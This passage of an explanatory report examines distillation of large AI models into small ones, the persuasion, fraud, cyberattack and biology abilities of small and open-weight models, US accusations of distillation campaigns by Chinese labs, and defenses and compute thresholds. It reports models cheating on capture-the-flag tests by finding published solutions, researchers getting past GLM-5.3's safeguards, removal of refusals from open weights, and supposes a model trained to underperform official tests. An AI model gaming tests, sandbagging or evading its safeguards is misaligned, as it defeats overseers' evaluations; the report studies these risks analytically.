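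In one of the three cases behind the estimate, Epoch AI compared the scores of R1's students with the compute that ordinary models would need to reach them. The saving was several-fold on GPQA and at least a hundredfold on MATH. DeepSeek trained these students on text written by R1, not on R1's full probabilities as Epoch AI's article says, so someone without access to a teacher's parameters could make similar savings.

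The second case is Olmo 3, an open model that outperformed the best open models of its size on several tests after training on a sixth as many tokens. Its developers used other methods besides distillation, so Epoch AI treats the sixfold reduction in tokens as an upper limit on what distillation contributed.

The third is OpenAI's "mini" models. Their speed suggests that they have several times fewer parameters than the full versions, but people comparing answers from GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini preferred the full model only about 56% of the time. The mini models often do worse, however, on tests that require a lot of factual knowledge.

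These cases show different kinds of savings. Olmo 3 needed less training text, while the mini models needed fewer parameters. Having fewer parameters doesn't reduce training compute proportionally if the developer overtrained the models. Epoch AI calls the evidence patchy and says it only weakly supports a several-fold saving.

Epoch AI gives two more reasons why distillation might help less in practice. A leading laboratory can keep its best model to itself or offer it only to selected customers. Developers who copy a model would probably still have to do their own large-scale reinforcement learning to get good reasoning across many kinds of tasks, and they would need the software and practice problems for it. Epoch AI's best guess is that distillation shrinks a tenfold compute gap severalfold but doesn't close it.

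Epoch AI's estimate of a several-fold saving is larger than the quarter to a half that Busbridge and colleagues calculated. This is partly because Busbridge and colleagues measured how well a student predicts ordinary web text, while Epoch AI looked at test scores, which a few billion tokens of well-chosen solutions can raise a great deal. Epoch AI also leaves out the compute used to train the teacher, because a developer copying an existing model doesn't have to train it.

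## Which dangerous abilities have small models shown?

Small models have shown dangerous abilities most clearly in persuasion and fraud. They have had some success in computer attacks, while the evidence on biology comes almost entirely from larger models. The leading open-weight models can have hundreds of billions of parameters, so tests of open-weight models are not necessarily evidence about small ones, though people often cite them that way. An attacker can download one of these large models and avoid the developer's monitoring, but running it takes far more memory than a laptop has.

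### Persuasion and fraud

Puri simulated campaigns of disinformation, phishing, voice-cloning fraud and deepfakes, and found that ten old V100 chips were more than enough for any of them. The calculation, for models with fewer than 30 billion parameters, had four steps:

1. Puri chose a documented past case for each kind of campaign. One was an automated campaign around the Brexit referendum, with about 50,000 to 100,000 posts. Another was an email scam that cost a company millions of dollars.
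2. Puri broke each campaign into pieces of text, images and audio that a model would have to generate over a given period.
3. Puri generated each kind of content on a V100 chip and measured the computation and memory traffic.
4. Nobody knows exactly how long the posts would be or how sharp the images, so Puri repeated the calculation with many different values.

For every campaign, a single V100 or an Apple M2 Ultra, a desktop computer chip, could handle much of the resulting range.

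A rough calculation shows why so little hardware is enough. Suppose a model with 7 billion parameters writes 100,000 posts of 50 tokens each. At 2 FLOP per parameter for each token, this takes 7 × 10^16 FLOP. A chip that performs 10 trillion operations a second, which is below a V100's peak, would finish in about two hours.

Puri also measured five ordinary workloads, including predicting protein structures and transcribing customer calls. Each took more computing than any of the campaigns. With the computing needed for one biomedical experiment, an attacker could generate hundreds of millions of pieces of synthetic content.

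The simulation doesn't test whether the content would fool anyone. Puri concedes this, but expects models of this size to be able to carry out the campaigns soon, if they can't already.

The best evidence of a dangerous ability in small models is for political persuasion. Puri cites a 2025 experiment by Hackenburg and colleagues that tested open models with as few as 7 billion parameters. These models were more persuasive than a human control group and as persuasive as many larger models. The experiment used single messages, so it doesn't show how well a small model would keep up a long conversation with a suspicious victim.

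The evidence on phishing is less direct. Heiding and colleagues found in 2024 that phishing emails written by Anthropic's Claude 3.5 were as persuasive as those written by human experts. Claude 3.5 is proprietary, but Puri points out that several open models with under 32 billion parameters have since overtaken it on Chatbot Arena, the voting site now called LMArena. These rankings are weak evidence of a model's ability to commit fraud, because voters may prefer an answer for reasons unrelated to deception.

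Even smaller models can produce fake images and voices. In a 2023 study by Bray and colleagues, people correctly identified deepfake faces only about 60% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. The faces came from StyleGAN2, which has fewer than a billion parameters. Warren and colleagues reported a similar detection rate in 2024 for synthetic speech from several generators, one with fewer than 10 million parameters. The generators in both studies are years old, and fakes from newer ones are probably harder to detect. The older generators are not language models and did not need a large teacher, so the first-time cost of this kind of fraud was already low.

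It is harder to tell how much harm small models have caused. The FBI reported losses of $2.9 billion from business email scams in 2023 and named generative AI as a key driver, but reports of such crimes rarely identify the model used. The model is known for DeepNude, an app for making fake nude images, which used a variant of a small image model called pix2pix. Copies of the app are still in use.

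### Cyberattack

Two studies from 2026 tested small models directly. *From Billion-Scale to Million-Scale Language Models* tested whether open-weight models with fewer than 2 billion parameters could write malicious code for an attacker who had already broken into a system. The 1.5-billion-parameter model did much better than the smaller ones, but the researchers concluded that size alone did not explain success. Since only one model showed this jump, it may reflect how the developer trained that model. The researchers left open whether such models could work as part of real malware.

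*Tiny Enough to Break In* (2026) connected an off-the-shelf small model to real software tools. It describes its results as a lower bound because the model had no extra training for attacks. It also cites earlier work in which a 7-billion-parameter model with such training performed about as well as much larger commercial models. However, a simulation can hide mistakes that matter on a real computer, such as badly formed commands.

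#### Tests of the leading open-weight models

In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, published a more detailed comparison, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* AISI gave models 70 short security tasks, with five attempts at each. The easiest tasks suited a technical person with little security experience, and the hardest suited someone with at least ten years of it.

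| Open-weight model | Similar proprietary model | Lag | Cost per task, open | Cost per task, proprietary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months | $6.12 | $15.17 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months | $0.28 | $12.50 |

The costs are based on advertised prices and cover only tasks that both models solved every time. In 2025, AISI measured a lag of 6 to 10 months.

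AISI also ran the models on The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a company network of about 20 machines. AISI estimates a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it. GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had released almost seven months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was also seven months older and had never been a leading model for cyberattacks.

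The open models were therefore further behind on the long task than on the short ones, though AISI considers this weaker evidence because it has fewer such simulations. AISI also can't tell whether the models got stuck because they lacked security skills or because they couldn't sustain a long plan. The simulated network had no active defenders, so a real one could be harder to attack. AISI chose these two models as candidates for the strongest open-weight model of any size, so their scores are not evidence about models that fit on a laptop.

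In April 2026, the frontier models Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made some of the largest gains AISI had seen. AISI warned that open-weight models might not match those gains as quickly. In July, AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K3 on ExploitBench. This benchmark measures whether a model can turn a known vulnerability into a complete working attack, according to NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that the leading American models averaged 76.2% on 41 vulnerabilities in the Chrome browser's V8 engine. Kimi K3 scored far lower, but higher than GLM-5.2.

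The Decoder's headline suggests distillation may explain the gap. This is plausible because a student model learns mainly what its training text covers, and a teacher that refuses to write attacks provides no examples of them. But developing an attack also takes many steps, and the open-weight models in AISI's tests were further behind on long tasks anyway.

By September, an open-weight model could also build complete attacks without human help, according to *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026). The model, GLM-5.3, came from the Chinese company Zhipu AI. Only five months earlier, Anthropic, where the researchers work, had announced Mythos Preview, the first model with this ability. In simulated tests, the researchers got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time.

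Anthropic competes with Zhipu, so independent assessments matter here. CAISI described GLM-5.3 as the most cyber-capable open-weight model. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* also ranks it first among open-weight models on Epoch AI's index of cyber tests. The best proprietary models had reached the same score six to seven months earlier.

Some test scores in this field are too high because models cheat, for example by finding a published solution online. *Every Model Cheats* (2026) examines this problem in 22 open and proprietary models, using 23 "capture-the-flag" challenges, in which a model must exploit a weakness to find a hidden piece of text. A model that finds the solution online may fail against a real system that has no published solution.

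#### OpenAI's worst-case study

In August 2025, OpenAI released two open-weight models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, with about 120 billion and 20 billion parameters. Before the release, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues tried to find out how dangerous the larger one could become (*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, 2025). They acted as a skilled attacker with at least a million dollars' worth of computing, who could train an existing model further but could not build one like it from scratch.

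Training on 264 capture-the-flag challenges barely improved the model's score on professional-level challenges, and the model still scored lower than OpenAI's proprietary o3. On five simulated networks, every model tested scored 0% without hints. Most failures came from a general weakness at long tasks. The models managed their time badly, struggled with their tools or abandoned promising approaches too soon.

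Repeated attempts could make up for some of this weakness. Wallace and colleagues estimated that gpt-oss-120b would need 367 attempts at each professional challenge to solve 75% of them. Small models are cheap to run repeatedly, but repetition is useful mainly when failures go unnoticed, for instance when an attacker searches public source code for flaws. Hundreds of failed attempts on a live system would probably alert its owner.

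Newer models have surpassed these results. Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones in April 2026. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (December 2026) reports that both models, with their safeguards disabled, broke into a better-defended simulated network in every completed run. The 2025 study is still a useful measurement of one model, but its low scores don't show what an open-weight model can do now.

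#### Attackers already use open models

In November 2026, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*, a warning about attacks in which AI agents do much of the work. The agency had seen a clear increase in these attacks since September, according to *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026). Attackers were combining freely available hacking software with cheap, capable open models, or with proprietary models accessed through illegal resellers.

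The agents exploited only known weaknesses, and their tools gave them only what a typical attacker could already obtain. But they worked faster than people, searched more thoroughly and cost little to run in large numbers. They were easy to detect, although the NCSC warns that future versions may be stealthier.

This is good evidence that open models have lowered the running cost of ordinary attacks. Martin doesn't say how large the models are, so some of these attackers may be renting servers to run large ones. Some of the increase may also come from illegal resale rather than open models.

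### Biology and chemistry

OpenAI's framework for severe risks rates a model's biological capability as "High" if it could give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. Wallace and colleagues trained gpt-oss-120b further to see whether it could reach that level, then gave it four tests:

- On long written answers about the stages of creating a biological threat, it beat the expert baseline of about 20%.
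- On unwritten laboratory know-how, it scored one point higher than o3.
- On finding errors in published laboratory procedures, it remained below the expert baseline of 54%, which is the score at the 80th percentile of experts.
- On troubleshooting 52 procedures that experts had used themselves and that were not available online, it did better than other open-weight models but worse than o3.

The nonprofit SecureBio also helped run four outside tests, including one on troubleshooting in virology. On average, the model scored about the same as o3 on these tests, and 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek's R1-0528 with web browsing.

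OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) concludes that the larger model did not reach the High level, even after extra training, and that another open-weight model already scored as well or nearly as well on most of the biology tests. OpenAI was judging its own product, but its comparison probably underestimates the other open models, because they did not receive the same training.

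Wallace and colleagues point out that a series of releases can add up to a large increase in risk, even if each new model adds little compared with those already available. They warn that even small open models may reach the High level if progress continues at a similar pace.

The study left out gpt-oss-20b, so it can't show how virology scores change with model size. A useful comparison would use the same test on several sizes of one model family, with the same training and tools. Larger models would probably do better, because these tests require specialized facts, and small models store fewer of them and are worse at looking them up.

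In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters that reached 50% on WMDP-Bio, a four-option test of knowledge related to biological weapons. Random guessing would give 25%, but they found that always choosing the longest answer gives 46%. A small model's score on this test may therefore reflect little more than skill at answering multiple-choice questions.

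Frontier models are now well beyond the level of gpt-oss. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, they outperform experts with doctorates at answering open-ended chemistry and biology questions, writing laboratory procedures and troubleshooting experiments. OpenAI was already treating its proprietary ChatGPT Agent as High in biology and chemistry when it released gpt-oss. There is even less evidence on small models in chemistry than in biology, since OpenAI included chemistry questions in the training but tested gpt-oss on biology.

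All these tests measure the advice that models give. A person who wants to make a weapon also needs materials, equipment and the skill to use them, and a better model supplies only part of that.

### Autonomous work

An AI system that can work for hours without supervision could run a cyberattack from beginning to end, or sustain a fraud against many victims at once. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* puts frontier models' success rate on hour-long software tasks at over 40%, up from less than 5% in late 2023. GPT-6 Astra's success on the simulated network in December 2026 suggests the best models can now do much more.

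Small models can do some of this work, as Inkling 2 Mini's flight simulator shows. But nobody was trying to stop that model, and there was no attacker whom a single mistake could expose.

Small error rates compound over the steps of an attack. If a model gets only one try at each of 32 steps, the number in The Last Ones, a 99% success rate per step lets it complete the attack 72% of the time, but a 95% rate only 19% of the time. A real model can often retry a failed step, so the gap may be smaller in practice, but the smaller model would need to notice its mistakes and recover from them.

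AI research is another kind of autonomous work that could be dangerous, because a model that improves other models might speed up progress beyond anyone's control. Wallace and colleagues did not test gpt-oss for this ability because they considered the model far from the High level and thought a little extra training would not change that.

### Do safeguards pass from teacher to student?

The developer of a proprietary model usually trains it to refuse dangerous requests. Monitoring and filtering add protection, but they depend on the developer's servers, so a student model running on someone else's computer doesn't have them.

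A student model could learn to refuse dangerous requests from its teacher, because refusals are part of the text the teacher writes. There is little direct evidence on whether this happens, but the way distillation works suggests that it depends on the training examples. If the developer sends the teacher dangerous requests and keeps its refusals, the student will probably learn to refuse similar requests, but if all the examples are mathematics problems, the student sees no refusals. The choice of prompts also matters when the teacher grades the student's own text, because the teacher can discourage a dangerous answer only if a prompt leads the student to write one.

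Developers also have ordinary reasons to leave refusals out of training data. When DeepSeek collected reasoning samples for R1's students, it kept only correct answers, which would exclude refusals. A student may still refuse some requests because the model it was built from did, but the new training may weaken that tendency.

A teacher's refusals can also protect against misuse by limiting what the student learns. If the teacher won't explain how to carry out an attack, the student has no explanation to copy. But the teacher can still teach it to program, plan and find mistakes, all of which are useful in an attack. Safeguards on the teacher are therefore likely to work better against the transfer of specialized knowledge than of general skills.

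People who have a model's parameters can usually remove its refusals. None of the safeguards O'Brien and colleagues tested, including filtering, stopped every attempt to regain the missing abilities.

### Filtering the training data

O'Brien and colleagues tried to keep the model from learning dangerous knowledge by filtering its training text. They flagged documents containing terms related to biological threats. In one version, they used a small classifier to decide which flagged documents to remove from a later phase of training. The stricter version removed every flagged document, about 8% of all documents in the main phase and 9% in the later one.

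They then trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens of filtered or unfiltered text. Each training run took about 2.3 × 10^22 FLOP by the usual formula, and filtering added less than 1%.

The filtered models scored near chance on a version of the biology test that did not show the answer options together. Their general knowledge and common-sense reasoning were not noticeably worse. The protection lasted through 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens of related scientific text, more than ten times as much as earlier safeguards had withstood. Further training on ordinary Wikipedia articles did not restore the knowledge either.

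O'Brien and colleagues also tried adding false information about biological threats, written by Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but this did not clearly improve on filtering alone.

OpenAI's experience suggests that a filter has to remove most of the relevant text. The company roughly halved the amount of some biology data in gpt-oss's training, yet the model did about as well on biology tests as o4-mini, a proprietary model of similar general ability trained without that reduction. After such a cut, a model can still learn many of the facts from the remaining copies. O'Brien and colleagues note that several companies report filtering their data but don't say precisely what they removed or how well it worked.

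These results don't show whether filtering would still work after distillation. DeepSeek trained R1's student models on 4.3 billion tokens of R1's text, about 14 times as much as O'Brien and colleagues used in their test. A teacher model can also explain a subject more clearly than scientific papers do, so its text might restore missing knowledge faster.

The subject of the teacher's text probably matters more than the amount. A filtered model trained on mathematical reasoning would gain little knowledge of viruses, but one trained on detailed biology lessons could learn what the filter had removed. To keep the protection, a developer would therefore have to filter the teacher's text as well as the original training data.

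Distillation might even help remove dangerous abilities. O'Brien and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment by Lee and colleagues (not the Lee group that looked for traces of teachers in models' answers), who used distillation on filtered data to make a student that lacked a chosen ability. The experiment used models with at most 500 million parameters and tested their resistance to at most 500 steps of further training, so it is unclear whether the method would work for models large enough to be dangerous.

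## Would restricting access to large models slow the spread?

Distillation requires a teacher model, and the developers of the strongest models decide who can use them. If they could block people who want to distill their models, small models with dangerous abilities might appear later, leaving more time to prepare defenses. The delay would be long only if those people depend heavily on the strongest models and can't find other teachers.

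Most of the public evidence comes from a dispute between American and Chinese companies over large models. The dispute matters for small models because several of the Chinese companies publish their models' parameters, so anyone can use those models as teachers.

### The accusations

In February 2026, three leading American developers each reported that others were copying their models. OpenAI told a House committee that DeepSeek employees had got around its access restrictions to collect its models' answers, according to Just Security. Lawfare reports that Google cited an attack involving 100,000 queries to Gemini. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reports over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, and attributes them to three Chinese companies.

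| Company | Exchanges | Abilities it sought | Anthropic's grounds for naming it |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers | Request data led to particular researchers |
| Moonshot | over 3.4 million | Agent tasks, programming, vision | Request data matched profiles of senior staff |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | Programming, use of tools | Request data and timing matched its product plans |

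Anthropic also compared internet addresses and, in some cases, heard from other companies that had seen the same users. It described this evidence without publishing the records, so outsiders can't check the attribution.

If each exchange produced about 5,000 tokens, as R1's samples did, DeepSeek collected less than a billion tokens and MiniMax about 65 billion. Both amounts are small fractions of the trillions of tokens used in the first phase of training. But a thousand examples were enough to nearly double s1's score on a mathematics contest, so even DeepSeek's collection could have been useful in later training.

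In April, the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, also accused foreign organizations, mainly in China, of industrial-scale copying, but added that the copies lacked the originals' full capabilities, according to the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026). In July, Kratsios accused Moonshot of stealing American technology. US officials claimed the company had copied models including Anthropic's Fable 5, as Shen (2026) reported in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*.

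The broadest accusation came on September 8 from the National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the FBI. Their *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) names DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI (also called Zhipu AI). The agencies allege that these companies have extracted billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. They list the models and skills that several of the companies copied, and claim that Moonshot used a significant amount of Fable 5's output to train Kimi K3. They also call DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the cost of the copied data.

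Some details of the agencies' accusation are inconsistent. They write that DeepSeek copied twelve American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train V3 and R1. But DeepSeek first released R1 in January 2025, and most of the twelve came out later, according to Epoch AI's release dates. Those models could have helped only with later versions, such as the May 2025 update of R1. Two of them, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, came out in August and late September, after the stated period. Moonshot's list includes gpt-oss-20b, which OpenAI had published for anyone to download. These problems are a good reason to ask for the underlying records, though they don't make the accusation false.

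China's foreign ministry called the accusations unfounded, according to ABC News' *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026). DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.AI did not immediately respond to a request for comment. The commerce ministry said that developers around the world, including American ones, use distillation, and threatened countermeasures if the US acted against Chinese companies. Chen and Li add that the advisory provided no evidence, in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (2026) in the state-run *Global Times*.

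The ministry is right that American companies also learn from Chinese models, since Thinking Machines trained Inkling partly on text from Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. But Moonshot had published that model for others to use, whereas Anthropic doesn't offer commercial access to Claude in China. Shen reports that some AI experts objected to the word "theft" because nobody holds copyright in a model's output. Collecting that output can still break a developer's terms of use.

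### How much of the progress comes from copying?

The American agencies call distillation the core of these companies' strategy. If the agencies are right, losing access to American models would set the companies back badly. In *Open models recap*, a July 2026 podcast with Florian Brand of Prime Intellect, Lambert argues that distillation matters much less. Lambert has a stake in the question, as an opponent of restrictions on distillation, but gives specific technical reasons.

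Lambert accepts that Chinese developers train on text from American models. Reasoning traces that include tool use are excellent for teaching a model how to approach a new kind of task. After that stage, most of the improvement comes from reinforcement learning on millions of attempts at problems. In earlier generations of models, a million good examples could bring a model close to the frontier. Lambert thinks they now gain a developer a few months in a specific field.

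The technology writer Ben Thompson argues that reinforcement learning makes strong teachers more valuable, because they can grade a student's attempts. Anthropic's account gives this some support, since DeepSeek's requests to Claude included grading tasks. But Lambert recalls that Thinking Machines' final reinforcement learning run involved 20 to 40 million attempts, and Anthropic counted only about 150,000 exchanges of all kinds with DeepSeek. Claude can't have graded more than a small part of a run that size, although DeepSeek could have used Claude's grades to train its own grading model.

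Lambert and Brand offer other explanations for the Chinese companies' progress. The companies have far more computing power than they had for their previous models, and fewer customers to serve with it. Their research teams are small and concentrate on one model. A Moonshot engineer told Lambert that catching up also takes fewer resources than advancing the frontier. If copying alone were enough, other developers could easily match Kimi K3 by training on the text it generates.

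The dispute over Kimi K3 shows how hard it is to settle the question from outside. Moonshot employee Randy Xian pointed out that Fable 5 became public on July 1 and Kimi K3 launched on July 15, and that nobody trains a frontier model from scratch in two weeks. But figures in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) suggest that Fable 5 may have been first released around June 9.

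A developer can also add a teacher's text late in training. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's distillation campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its requests to that model within 24 hours. So although Fable can't account for most of Kimi K3's ability, it could have improved the last stages of training.

A direct test would be to train the same base model twice, once on text from the latest Claude model and once on text from an older open model. Brand doubts that anyone will publish such a test, because the developer would have to reveal how it obtained the Claude text.

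A rough calculation can suggest how long restricting access to large models might delay a company. Suppose its effective training budget grows tenfold a year through more chips and better methods. If distillation cuts the compute it needs by two-thirds, losing access to every teacher model would set it back about six months. If distillation cuts the compute by only one-third, the delay would be about two months. The growth rate is invented, and the calculation assumes that the restrictions work perfectly.

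### Defenses and their costs

#### Hiding the reasoning

Developers can hide the reasoning trace and show customers only the final answer. The *DistillGuard* experiment described earlier suggests that hiding the trace makes distillation less effective, because its student lost more than half its mathematics score after training on answers without their reasoning. But customers can then no longer check how the model reached its answer.

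Copiers may still find ways to extract hidden reasoning. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* describes an attempt that began in the first week of July 2026. The operators did not break OpenAI's encryption or gain direct access to stored conversations. OpenAI linked part of the activity to people associated with Moonshot, but Johnson (2026) notes in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* that it offered no hard evidence. The campaign began too late to have contributed much to Kimi K3.

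#### Detecting bulk use

A single request for training data can look like an ordinary question, so Anthropic searches for large numbers of similar requests from many accounts, all aimed at the same narrow skill. It also shares what it finds with other developers and cloud companies, which the American agencies recommend. Anthropic detected MiniMax's campaign this way before MiniMax had released the model it was training. But Anthropic hasn't reported what share of such campaigns it detects or how many requests get through before it does.

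Detection works best against broad copying. Someone who wants one narrow ability may need only the 6,000 or so examples that Gudibande and colleagues used, or the 1,000 used for s1. A customer could collect that many without standing out from ordinary heavy users.

#### Altering the answers

The American agencies also recommend subtly changing the answers given to suspected copiers, so that the text makes poor training data. Anthropic is developing safeguards of this kind that should not affect legitimate customers, but has not reported any results.

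Earlier experiments suggest that simply adding mistakes might not work very well. An automatic grader marked as wrong nearly half of the solutions used to train s1, and the student still improved greatly. In mathematics and programming, a copier can also check answers with software and discard the bad ones, as DeepSeek did with R1's answers. *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* reports that a copier can overcome some defenses with further training.

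Developers could also mistake honest customers for copiers. Suppose a developer has a million customers, of whom 1,000 are copiers, and its software flags 90% of the copiers and 1% of everyone else. It would flag 900 copiers and 9,990 honest customers. More than nine in ten of the people receiving worse answers would be honest, and they might not know that the answers had changed. Looking for patterns across accounts should reduce such errors, but a developer would need to be very sure that a customer was copying before altering answers about medicine or security.

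#### Limiting customers

Anthropic has tightened its checks on educational accounts, security research programs and startups, because copiers exploited these routes most often. These groups also include many honest users with good reasons to want access, and stricter checks delay them or shut them out.

Restrictions can also hurt defenders. Brand describes a report from Hugging Face, which hosts many open models, about an AI agent that tried to hack the company's systems. Staff wanted to analyze the attack with GPT and Claude, but the models' safeguards blocked them. They instead used GLM, a weaker open model that didn't block the analysis.

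#### Withholding the strongest models

A developer can also keep a model from the public or offer it only to selected customers. Brand's example is Anthropic's Mythos. Nearly six months after announcing Mythos Preview, Anthropic warned that Z.AI's GLM-5.3 rivaled the model at hacking, as Ruberry (2026) reported in *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*. Limited access therefore kept comparable abilities out of an open model for less than six months.

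The case doesn't show how long the delay would have been without the limits. The agencies allege that Z.AI copied other models that were on sale, including GPT-5.5. Anthropic also released Fable 5 during that time, so Z.AI may have had a stronger teacher for part of it.

Withholding models can also reduce outside testing. Chen and Li cite a *Financial Times* report that Anthropic declined to give its latest model to Britain's AI Security Institute for testing before release. According to that report, some in the British government feared that American companies were going along with their own government's protectionism.

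### Open models can teach too

All these defenses depend on the developer running the model on its own servers. Once a developer publishes the parameters, anyone can run the model and see its full reasoning and output probabilities. An open-weight model is therefore a more convenient teacher than a proprietary model of the same ability, and its developer can't withdraw it.

Kimi K3 is both open and strong. Cloutier and colleagues report that it may score higher than Fable 5 on their combination of four tests of agent work, though they still prefer Fable for their own work. It is far too large for a laptop, and Brand says that just loading it takes a whole server of Nvidia's B300 chips. But someone who wants to copy it can rent such a server, generate training text with the model, and train a much smaller student model on that text.

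The teacher may not need to be the strongest model available. Lambert says that the best open collection of reasoning examples still comes from QwQ-32B, an old Alibaba model, and that many researchers have failed to improve on that collection by using stronger teachers. If so, blocking access to the newest proprietary model would do little to stop someone from copying skills that open models already have. They would still need a more capable teacher to copy an ability that open models lack, such as building a particular kind of attack.

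#### How long until an open model catches up?

Restrictions on proprietary models can delay the copying of an ability only until an open model has it too. In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models had trailed the best proprietary ones by an average of four months since January. They scored 8 points lower on its index of many tests, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Individual models can be further behind. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, released in April, scored 151.6 on the index, below the 153.5 of Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which was then five months old.

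Open models may be further behind proprietary ones than public tests suggest. In the comparison of 17 tests described earlier, open models reached a given score 4 to 6 months after the first proprietary model did on public tests, and 8 to 10 months after on private ones. The researchers think the gap may be even larger in practical work, because developers tune their models to the kinds of tasks that tests contain. But private testers often run open models through outside companies to protect their questions, and technical faults there could make the models look worse than they are.

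The researchers also found that the gap had grown since early 2025. Cloutier and colleagues reach the opposite conclusion. They divide the history of language models into three eras and measure how long open models took to match the first leading proprietary model of each. The lag was 8.5 months for OpenAI's o1-preview, which began the era of reasoning models, and 4.8 months for Claude Opus 4.5, which they count as the start of the agent era. They conclude that the lag halves with each era.

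Three eras are too few to establish a trend, especially since Cloutier and colleagues chose both the models and the tests. For the agent era, they could have started with GPT-5.2, which scored higher than Opus 4.5 and took an open model 6 months to match. They concede that developers can train for public tests. The two results are partly compatible, because the gap can grow between breakthroughs even if open developers match each breakthrough sooner than the last.

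A delay of four or nine months is long enough to fix many known weaknesses in important software, but probably too short for slower defenses. The delay is longer for small models. Epoch AI estimated that those that run on a gaming graphics card are 6 to 12 months behind the frontier.

Restricting access to proprietary models might lengthen these waits if open developers such as Moonshot depend on those models as teachers, because slowing Moonshot's progress would also delay every model distilled from Moonshot's. Restrictions cannot slow the spread of abilities that open models already have.

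#### Could governments restrict open models instead?

Lambert says officials in Washington are considering ways to limit the use of the best Chinese open models in the United States. Such limits would not stop attackers in other countries, and could leave American defenders with worse tools than attackers have. Chen and Li report that nearly 200 American startups have asked the government to preserve their access to Chinese open models. Limits on publishing new models would address the problem more directly, but they would work only if every country with strong developers adopted them.

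### Why compute thresholds miss student models

Some rules use a training-compute threshold to identify dangerous models. A student model can fall below it because much of the compute behind its abilities went into training its teacher. Training the 32-billion-parameter student of R1 on the teacher's text took only about 2 × 10^21 FLOP, a five-thousandth of the 10^25 threshold in the European Union's AI Act. Including the compute used to train the student's base model and the teacher, and to generate the training text, brings the total to about 7 × 10^24 FLOP, which is still below the threshold.

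Some strong open models also fall below it. The table gives Epoch AI's compute estimates and scores on the same index of many tests.

| Model | Release | Training compute (FLOP) | Index score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (proprietary) | February 2025 | 3.3 × 10^25 | 142 |
| GPT-5 (proprietary) | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10^25 | 150 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 (open) | December 2025 | 4.2 × 10^24 | 146 |
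| Kimi K2.5 (open) | January 2026 | 5.8 × 10^24 | 148 |

Kimi K2.5 came within two points of GPT-5 using less than a tenth of the training compute, although Epoch AI calls its estimate of GPT-5's compute speculative. Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5 later, so it could use better methods. It may also have trained the model on text from other models, whose compute would not be included in an estimate of Kimi K2.5's own training.

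A threshold of 10^24 FLOP would cover both open models in the table. It would not cover the last step of making a student model, because anyone can start from a published base model. Regulators could try to count the teacher's compute too, but many models learn from several teachers or from web pages that contain chatbot answers, and nobody can reliably say how much each source contributed.

Regulators could instead limit how much computing people use to run models. Puri tested whether such a limit could stop small-model misuse without affecting ordinary work, and found that it could not. Ordinary workloads such as object recognition for self-driving cars, spam detection and the training of recommendation systems took more computing than any simulated misuse campaign. A limit strict enough to stop someone from generating phishing emails would therefore also stop a company from building a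 spam filter.

The same problem affects export controls. The two chips Puri used for comparison, Nvidia's V100 and Apple's M2 Ultra, were not under American export controls. Extending the controls to such hardware would hurt manufacturers, damage research partnerships and strain relations with other countries. Puri accepts that compute limits can still help against misuse that grows more harmful with scale, such as mass surveillance.

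Puri suggests testing models directly for dangerous abilities, whatever their size. This would catch a dangerous student model trained with very little compute. But a dishonest developer could train a model to do badly on the official tests, and regulators would need enough experts to keep the tests up to date. Testing would also have to happen before a developer published the parameters, since nobody can recall downloaded copies.
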